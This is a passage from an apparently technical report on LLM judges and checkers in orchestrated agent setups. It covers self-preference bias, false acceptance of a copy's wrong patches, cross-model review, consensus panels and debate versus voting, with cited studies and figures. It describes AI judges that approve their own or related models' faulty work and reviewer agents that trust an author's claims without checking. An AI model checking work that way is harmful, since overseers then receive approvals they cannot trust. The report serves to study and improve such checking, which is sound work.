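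The output can also carry the worker's mistaken claims into a fresh context. In a test of code-review agents, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some agents took the author's description or the existing code as evidence that the change was correct, without checking how it behaved. If the worker wrote a comment in a patch wrongly claiming that a function handles empty input, a fresh reviewer reads that comment too.

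A reviewer in a fresh context can also miss a faulty requirement if it receives that requirement along with the work. In the missile experiment by Ron and colleagues, several programs had errors because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. A fresh reviewer with the same specification could easily misread it in the same way and approve the error.

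## Whether model judges favour their own writing

A fresh reviewer could be more lenient towards a patch written by one of its copies, even without knowing who wrote it. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from another source. It differs from self-attribution bias, which depends on where the same text appears in the conversation.

When a model compares its own solution with a rival's and votes for its own, its solution may be better. But the model may also vote for its own solution when the rival's is better, or favour any text that resembles its own writing, whoever wrote it. Counting how often models vote for themselves doesn't distinguish these cases.

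### Preference that a model has earned

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general-knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. The models saw each pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. If a judge chose a different answer when the order changed, the result counted as a tie.

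Models that were better at solving the problems voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were usually correct. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own answer were right. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 960 of 1,000 such pairs. It votes for itself in 940 of those, and in 34 of the 40 pairs where it is wrong. Then 940 of its 974 votes for itself (96.5%) are right, but it still fails to catch 85% of its own errors. The first percentage resembles precision, and the second resembles a false acceptance rate.

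Models that solved problems more accurately also judged answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. This supports choosing a strong model as a judge, but not trusting its verdict on a question it got wrong.

### Recognition and familiarity

Model judges may rate their own writing better than it deserves because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models further on a small number of examples to tell their own summaries from others. Across different versions of this training, the models' preference for their own summaries rose in proportion to their ability to recognise them. The researchers described this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

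Models without such training mostly fail to recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones.

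When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10–11% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of them. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet. Explicit recognition of their own writing is therefore unlikely to explain self-preference in most judges.

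Familiarity is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require the judge to know who wrote anything. *Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a given model. The model reads the text and assigns a probability *p* to each successive word, given the words before it. For a text of *N* words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all words)

A text's perplexity is 4 for a model that gives each word a probability of one quarter, and 20 for a model that gives each word a probability of one twentieth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write words to which it assigns high probability.

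In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested eight models as judges, using a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the rival's. This difference of 52 points was the largest among the eight models. Three had negative scores, meaning they agreed with people more often when people preferred the rival's answer. GPT-4's score may overstate its favouritism, because people preferred the rival in only 278 of 2,238 cases, and many of those were probably close calls on which a fair judge could also disagree with them.

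The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most of the six models tested favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of the models showed little extra preference for their own answers. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is predictable, and it would favour other predictable text too. GPT-4 was not among the six because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities.

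Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, changed the style of the answers directly. They measured bias against a *gold judgment*, the combined verdict of three other models, which stands in for the true quality of the answers:

bias = share of wins the judge gives its own answers − share the gold judgment gives them

For example, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%. The gold judgment preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself rather than favouring itself. The gold judgment is only a rough standard, since it agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs.

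The bias of a Llama 3.1 8B model without assistant training fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when another model rewrote both answers in the same style. Style therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the bias in this case.

### A control for poor judgment

Even when the gold judgments are perfect, a judge that can't tell which answer is better may appear to favour itself. Suppose a judge votes at random, and its own answer is better in 30% of pairs. It votes for itself half the time, 20 percentage points more often than its answer is better, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

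Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. Their *preference score* is the probability that the judge votes for one answer over another. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, *L* its average preference score for its own answer in those pairs, and *I* the average in the pairs where its own answer is worse. Then:

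average preference for itself = *aL* + (1 − *a*)*I*

The term *aL* is credit the judge has earned, and (1 − *a*)*I* is unearned credit. Subtracting *a*, the share of votes its answers deserve, gives the bias:

bias = (1 − *a*)*I* − *a*(1 − *L*)

This is the unearned credit minus the merit the judge missed. For the random judge, it is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.20.

The control concerns *I*. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's, Roytburg and colleagues replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and had the judge vote again. Self-preference is whatever remains after subtraction:

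excess = score for its own worse answer − score for another model's worse answer

If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, it is bad at spotting the error no matter which model made it. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control. The table gives some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
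|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, general knowledge | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Each row is based on 20 to 123 examples, so the individual figures are uncertain. The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiments. GPT-4 judged other models' inferior summaries more generously than its own inferior ones, which weakens the original evidence for favouritism.

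The paper's abstract and body give incompatible accounts of its overall result. According to the abstract, 51% of the *examples* in earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of all the self-preference. According to the body, 50% of *experiments* lose significance, and 89.6% is instead the average share of measured self-preference that the control for the judges' uncertainty explains away.

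The version in the paper's body is almost certainly right, because the conclusion states that only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control, which is 100% minus 89.6%. The unit also appears to be the experiment (one combination of judge and dataset), since 28 of the 54 combinations in the main results remain significant.

The 89.6% is still harmful, because it consists of votes for worse answers that the judge would also have cast for another model's worse answer. If both models made the same mistake, the control subtracts the effect of that shared error along with that of random voting.

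### Passing criteria that the output fails

In all these experiments, the judge compared two answers. An orchestrator judging a single patch is more like the judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Those judges decided whether an output met each criterion in a rubric. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged their own and each other's outputs.

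Some of the criteria were instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Others were 5,685 tests for programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that the output had failed and calculated a ratio:

self-preference ratio = *F* for the judge's own outputs / average *F* for unrelated models' outputs

*F* is again the false acceptance rate, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Judges could be over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. The effect was much weaker on the simple instructions. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

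A very large ratio can come from small error rates. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so it rarely passed failing code from unrelated models. Even a modest rate of passing its own failing code would be many times higher. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

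GPT-5's ratio was 11.9 for code by gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same company. This suggests that shared errors matter more than authorship, since related models may misinterpret a problem in the same way.

The study also tested the two earlier explanations, recognition and familiarity, on nine open models. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for outputs of its own that it failed to identify. This fits the recognition hypothesis, but judges might instead identify text as their own because they agree with it. Familiarity wasn't a full explanation, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity.

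Self-preference can also distort published scores. HealthBench tests medical advice against 48,562 criteria, many of them matters of opinion, such as whether the tone is suitable. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five models and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. The true shifts may be somewhat larger, because the five-model majority included a model from each judge's family.

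### Why the studies disagree

Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no detectable preference for a model's own text. The data came from an earlier experiment in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person. Žatuchin split the share of votes for model *i*'s text by selector *j* into parts:

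share = average + appeal of *i*'s text + *j*'s general liking for model text + γ (only if *i* = *j*) + noise

The *own-model premium*, γ, is the extra support a text gets when the model choosing it also wrote it. For products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time, so the premium was 1.3 points. Across all three kinds of item it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, but could easily have missed one below three.

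All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Žatuchin declares a business interest in whether models have the same preferences.

This result doesn't contradict the rubric study, because the two measured different things. All the descriptions of a product used the same facts, so choosing among them was largely a matter of taste. The rubric study counted only failed outputs, which a judge could accept because of its own misunderstanding.

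Žatuchin also analysed an experiment in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and found an own-model premium of 14.8 points. A model's written answer repeats what it already believes, so this design cannot separate a preference for its own text from agreement with its own beliefs. The experiment included only four models, and the premium was barely significant.

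Judges can also have opposite biases that average out to near zero. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer whichever was shown first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others' answers most, by 23 points.

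Sonnet's result conflicts with its ratio of 1.8 on the programming tests only if self-preference is a fixed trait of a model. A judge may rate its own style harshly when two answers are equally good and still miss its own programming errors.

### Methods that reduce the bias

Changing the form of the judgment can reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found much less of it when judges checked outputs against criteria than when they compared two outputs directly. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

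A majority vote among five models from different companies lowered GPT-5's ratio on the programming tests from 20 to 4.2. On the simple instructions, the vote made no significant difference for any of the five models. Judges from different companies also wrongly pass some of the same criteria, which limits how many errors a vote can correct.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges stuck with their wrong answers less often when they reasoned before voting, and that judges trained in long reasoning did so least often. But with the control by Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B's excess in mathematics rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to +18.4 with it. In the rubric study, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the simple instructions from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio rose from 1.0 to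 about 1.6. A judge can therefore become more accurate overall while judging its own outputs and others' less evenly.

### When every candidate comes from a copy

Favouritism has no rival to act against when all the candidates come from copies. *Beyond the Surface* treats a judge's score for an answer as its quality *Q* plus a bias *b*. The probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

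P(prefers A) = σ((*Q*_A + *b*_A) − (*Q*_B + *b*_B))

The function σ turns the difference into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. If copies of the judge wrote both answers and both get the same bonus, the bonus cancels out and only quality affects the probability. The bonus no longer cancels out when one of the answers comes from another model.

A judge that favours familiar text might still be biased when comparing answers from its own copies, because one copy's answer can be more predictable than another's. The judge would then lean towards the more typical answer, which would be wrong on tasks where the model makes a systematic error and only an unusual attempt succeeds.

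When a judge grades a single patch written by its copy, a bonus for its own writing makes it more lenient, because there is no other patch with the same bonus to cancel it out. Suppose a judge scores patches out of ten and approves those above 6. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and average 7 for correct patches and 5 for wrong ones. The judge then approves 75% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones. A one-point bonus for its copies' work raises these rates to 91% and 50%, so correct patches go from being 3.0 times as likely to be approved as wrong ones to only 1.8 times. Raising the threshold to 7 would offset the bonus, but only if wrong patches get no larger a bonus than correct ones. Errors that the judge shares with its copies break this condition because they raise the scores of wrong patches in particular, and rewriting all the patches in one style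 would not remove these errors.

An orchestrator that checks only its copies' work therefore needs to know its false acceptance rate on that work, whether or not the rate differs for other models' work. Measuring GPT-5 on unrelated models' code would have underestimated this rate by a factor of 20. A judge with no self-preference can also be a bad checker. On general knowledge, Gemma 2 27B gave 43% of its vote to its own worse answers and 42% to other models' worse answers. It was almost impartial, but it missed a large share of the errors in both.

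## A copy compared with a different model as checker

An orchestrator could have a different model check the subagent's patch. That model may be better or worse at judging patches than a copy of the subagent, and it may make mistakes on different patches than the subagent does. If the results improve, either greater skill or different mistakes could be the reason. The distinction matters most when the orchestrator already uses the strongest model available, because switching can't give it a more skilled checker and can help only if the new checker makes different mistakes.

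The formula for the false acceptance rate, *F* = E[*m*] + Cov(*w*, *m*)/E[*w*], separates the checker's skill from its tendency to miss errors on the tasks where the worker fails. E[*m*], the average chance of missing an error, reflects the first, and the covariance reflects the second. In the earlier example, the checker missed only 15% of planted errors but accepted 51% of the worker's actual wrong outputs. A different model that missed 30% of errors on every task would miss twice as many planted errors but accept only 30% of this worker's wrong outputs.

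### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks covered logic formulas, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and general and specialist knowledge. Each checker received a problem and an answer, then generated written reasoning and a verdict of correct or incorrect. They compared checks by the model that produced the answer, by another model of the same family (such as a larger Llama 3), and by a model from a different family.

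Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. The more a worker's solutions resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

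Training in reasoning widened the gap between self-checking and checking other model families. It raised the problem-solving accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%. As checkers, the trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Their gain from self-checking fell, while their gain from checking other families rose.

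Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving. If so, the errors left for a copy to catch would mainly be ones that a similar check had already missed. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases show that a model appears to check its work, but not that the check succeeds.

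Part of the advantage of checking other families may come from weaker workers, which leave more errors to filter out. Lu and colleagues averaged each checker's results over all workers from other families, and most of these workers are weaker than a strong checker. If a checker approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, accuracy among the answers it approves is 33 points higher than the worker's own accuracy when the worker is right half the time, but only 8 points higher when the worker is right 90% of the time. This arithmetic can't explain the higher false acceptance rates, though a strong model's remaining errors may be harder for any checker to spot.

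All kinds of checker helped most on Sudoku, logic formulas and the two sets of mathematics problems. They helped less on matrix multiplication, where checking an answer is no easier than computing it, and on questions that depend on knowledge. Checks by other models tended to help more on tasks that models found easier to solve, but self-checks did not.

### Two coding models reviewing each other

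An orchestrator usually has a fixed worker and must choose a checker for it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. The reviewer saw the problem and a draft program, could not run code, and had to return either the draft or a corrected version. Hidden tests then determined whether the returned program worked.

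| Draft by | Without review | Reviewed by a copy | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) |

Review by a copy improved GPT-5.5's work considerably, and review by Claude improved it somewhat more. Claude's work did not improve after review by a copy, and it got worse after review by GPT-5.5. That decline was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons).

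The models' difference in ability could explain both results from cross-model review. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems alone, so a Claude reviewer that ignored GPT-5.5's drafts and solved the problems from scratch would have done slightly better than the actual review. GPT-5.5's reviews moved Claude's results towards GPT-5.5's lower success rate. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from the difference in ability.

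Each reviewer repaired three of Claude's ten failed programs, so GPT-5.5 did worse only because it broke more of the working ones. It broke 12% of Claude's correct programs, compared with 7% of its own. In one case it replaced a working method for computing running medians with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues read selected cases and suspect that GPT-5.5 tended to rewrite programs when unsure, though they did not measure how often. If the reviewer had given only a verdict, the same doubts would have added a round of work but left the correct program intact.

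Some of the improvement for GPT-5.5 came from fixing formatting rather than bugs. In one repair the researchers describe, Claude only removed surrounding formatting marks that had prevented the grading program from reading the code. The researchers did not count how many repairs were of this kind, so the share of the gain that came from better code is unknown.

Claude's self-review produced no gain, which fits the explanation Lu and colleagues propose. Claude spent an average of 86 seconds on a draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, so it may already have caught most of the errors a second reading could reveal.

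Developers already use reviewers from other model families. GitHub's command-line coding assistant can have GPT-5.5 review the work of Claude models and a Claude model review the work of GPT models (GitHub, 2026). In an earlier test, GitHub found that giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult coding problems. GitHub attributes the benefit to a different perspective, but it reports no comparison with a second Sonnet as reviewer, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4's skill or from having any review at all.

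### Separating skill from difference

A clearer test is to have every model check every other model's work as well as its own. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models that answered questions about medical images. The checker examined each image again in several ways, such as answering a rephrased question or describing the evidence without reference to the answer. A small statistical model combined the results into a risk score. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

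| Answers by | Checked by the same model | Checked by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.836 |

GPT-5.4 was the best checker for all four models' answers, including its own. Switching from self-checking to GPT-5.4 therefore helped the other three models, but switching to a different checker would have made the checks on GPT-5.4's answers worse. Zhou and colleagues write that every model performed worst on its own outputs, but in their figures GPT-5.4 did marginally worse on Gemini's.

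The results allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from using a more skilled checker and how much from using a different model. On all answers together, GPT-5.4 scored 0.821 as a checker and Claude 0.689, a lead of 0.132. On Claude's answers, GPT-5.4 led by 0.196. By this measure, GPT-5.4's greater general skill accounts for about two thirds of the improvement for Claude, and a little over half for Gemini and Qwen. These shares probably overstate the role of skill, because the scores on all answers include each model's poor checks of its own answers.

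*Verification Mirage* reports that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after accounting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors got past judges in general. Using a different model as the checker therefore has some value in itself, but that benefit can be too small to make up for the checker being weaker.

### Whether another model finds different errors

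If a different model has an advantage as a reviewer, it should show in which errors the model finds. Song, whose comparison of overlaps between reviews by copies appears above, also had three other models review the same 30 artifacts by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1% when it saw only the artifact, compared with 28.6% for a fresh copy of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.0% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%. None of the three scores differed significantly from the copy's.

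The other models found somewhat different errors. Two fresh reviews by copies overlapped by 52.2%, while a copy's review overlapped by 46.1% with one by GPT-5.4 and by 36.5% with one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a reviewer that finds few errors can't share many with a better one, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a reviewer is useful.

Song then found that one review by a copy and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by copies caught 42.7%, a significant difference. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 gave most of this 14-point advantage. On the 29 artifacts where all the reviews succeeded, they caught 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair caught 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

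The better choice may also depend on the type of work under review. On technical tutorials, all the other models scored higher than any form of review by Claude. On code, a fresh copy had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it also saw the original request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but the copy scored higher because it reported fewer findings that matched no planted error. Song did not test these differences for significance.

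A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. By Song's keyword-based count, 9.4% of the other models' unmatched findings reflected such gaps, and most of these were false claims that some tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer that doesn't know about a recent library function could reject a correct patch that uses it.

These results have the weaknesses described earlier, and the share of errors found varied between runs, from 30.0% to 42.7% for two copies and from 44.7% to 56.7% for the mixed pair. Using planted errors probably also understates the value of a different model, because it gives copies little chance to repeat the worker's blind spots.

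### Agreement between different models

Different models can also check an answer by solving the problem themselves. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 candidate solutions for each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The method selected the candidate answer that most of these three models had reached.

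Liu compared this *cross-model consensus* with the most common answer among the 12 candidates and with the candidate that Qwen itself rated highest. The last column shows how often at least one candidate was correct, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach.

| Test | Most common answer | Qwen's own rating | Cross-model consensus | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
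| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Consensus did better than Qwen's ratings on all seven benchmarks in the study, but again this may be because the other models are better at the problems, not because they differ from Qwen. Liu therefore also compared panels of different models with panels made by sampling one model repeatedly, keeping the panel size and the members' average accuracy the same. The mixed panels were clearly more accurate only on AIME 2024, by 12.5 to 16.7 points, and that test has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

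The panel's accuracy also depended on its members' skill. When Liu removed one member at a time, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70% to 50% without either Claude or Kimi, but rose to 77% without either Qwen or DeepSeek. Liu concedes that a vote does not beat the panel's best member when its members differ greatly in ability. The vote can still be useful if nobody knows which member is best.

Different models' errors are less correlated than those of copies, but still far from independent. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula for effective votes, even an unlimited panel of copies would count as only about 1.5 independent votes, and an unlimited panel of models from different families as about 2.1.

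Consensus can't detect an error that every member makes. If *p* is a model's chance of solving a problem and *s* the chance that a model that fails gives the most tempting wrong answer, the share of problems on which all *M* members agree on that answer is:

P(all give the same wrong answer) = *s*^*M* × E[(1 − *p*)^*M*]

The average is over problems of varying difficulty. Adding members lowers this share, but slowly if *s* is high and some problems are too hard for nearly every model. Four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, partly because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. On GPQA this happened on six of 198 questions. Two of those were grading mistakes, and the other four came from shared habits. In one chemistry problem, for example, all four gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

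An orchestrator could compare patches by what they do, since a correct patch can be written in more than one way. On 164 short programming tasks, Liu ran the four models' programs on the same inputs. When all four programs produced identical outputs, the selected program passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed.

### What a different checker needs

An orchestrator could also keep the lenient copy and require approval from a second checker. As with repeated approvals from copies, this adds nothing if the second checker always gives the same verdict as the first. Different errors alone don't make the second checker useful, though. If it approved half of all patches at random, its errors would be unrelated to the copy's, and the false acceptance rate would fall from 60% to 30%. But it would also reject half of the correct patches, so the likelihood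 ratio of approval would stay at 1.58.

A different model adds information to the copy's check only if it can tell correct patches from wrong ones among those the copy approves. To do this, it must be skilled enough and must not miss the same errors as the copy. To replace the copy, it needs a higher likelihood ratio than the copy's on this worker's outputs, and greater skill alone can be enough to achieve that.

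Current coding agents often fail on the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code left by the last. On their first attempts, all ten models failed 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the models failed independently, the expected number of chains with a unanimous result would be less than one. The stronger models mostly completed the chains that weaker models completed, plus some others.

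Cuadron and Gupta also asked models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge finished code without knowing who had written it. The models were right only 53% of the time. When reviewers are this close to guessing, an orchestrator gains little by replacing one with another.

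## Copies that discuss and vote: conformity and deference

When one copy's verdict may be wrong, an orchestrator can collect verdicts from several. For instance, five copies could each judge whether the subagent's patch fixes the bug, and the orchestrator could take the majority verdict. It could also have them read one another's reasons before voting, so that a copy that has found a fault might convince the rest.

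### Voting and debating

In a *majority vote*, each copy answers the same question without seeing the other answers, and a program picks the most common answer. *Multi-agent debate* begins the same way and then adds rounds:

1. Each copy answers alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each copy receives the question again with its own last answer, the other copies' answers and a request to use them as advice for a new answer.
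3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program takes a vote among the final answers.

In some versions each copy reads only a few of the others, or a separate judge picks the winner.

Researchers introduced this kind of debate in 2023. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes copies of one model that revise their answers until they agree, and reports better results than when a model corrects itself. But a debate among five copies also includes a vote among them, so the vote alone could explain such a gain.

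*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One copy | Vote, no debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
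| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate scored slightly higher than voting on a few tests. On common-sense questions, for example, Qwen reached 85.7% after two rounds of debate and 83.0% with a plain vote. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored about 94% on school mathematics with either method, compared with 76% for a single copy.

Voting works only if a program can tell which answers are the same, so an orchestrator can more easily hold a vote on verdicts about a patch than on the patches themselves.

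### Why debate can leave the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which each copy's belief is a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that a copy gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. (Formally, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights and then draws its answer from that set, which gives the same overall probability.) After each round, each copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

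Let *p* be a copy's belief in the correct answer, *S* the sum of its weights and *n* the number of answers it reads. The theorem has a symmetry condition: the average belief in the correct answer among the copies it reads must equal its own belief *p*. On average, *np* of the answers it reads are then correct. Since the weight on the correct answer was *Sp* before the round, the expected belief afterwards is:

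E[new *p*] = (*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

In a sequence with this property, called a *martingale*, the expected next value equals the current value, given everything that has happened so far. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall in any round but isn't expected to grow if the gambler keeps playing.

Identical copies that all read every answer satisfy the condition, because they start with the same weights and always add the same counts. Suppose three copies each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. After one round, their shared belief depends on how many of them answered correctly.

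| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. A vote on the first answers would be right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after the round would be right 64.2%. The vote gets worse because all three copies have now read the same answers. If two of those answers were wrong, every copy becomes more likely to be wrong in the second round.

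Voting helps in this model as long as each copy is more likely to give the correct answer than any other answer. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of copies grows. When the language model favours a wrong answer to a question, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong, as in the example with the hard tenth of tasks.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every answer adds the same weight, whether it is right or wrong and however good its reasons are, so the copies count answers without checking them. It therefore shows that counting answers repeatedly adds nothing on average, but not that copies can't recognise a good argument.

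Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat during the debates, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's arithmetic results are an exception, with the vote's accuracy falling from 99% before the debate to 67% after five rounds. Neutral debate could have lowered it only to about 81%, the accuracy of a single copy, so the discussion seems to have done harm on this test.

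Choi and colleagues tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. After five rounds, these rules raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, both below the 76.9% from a plain vote. Freezing every correct answer as soon as it appeared raised the average to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the correct answers.

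### Assumptions under which debate helps

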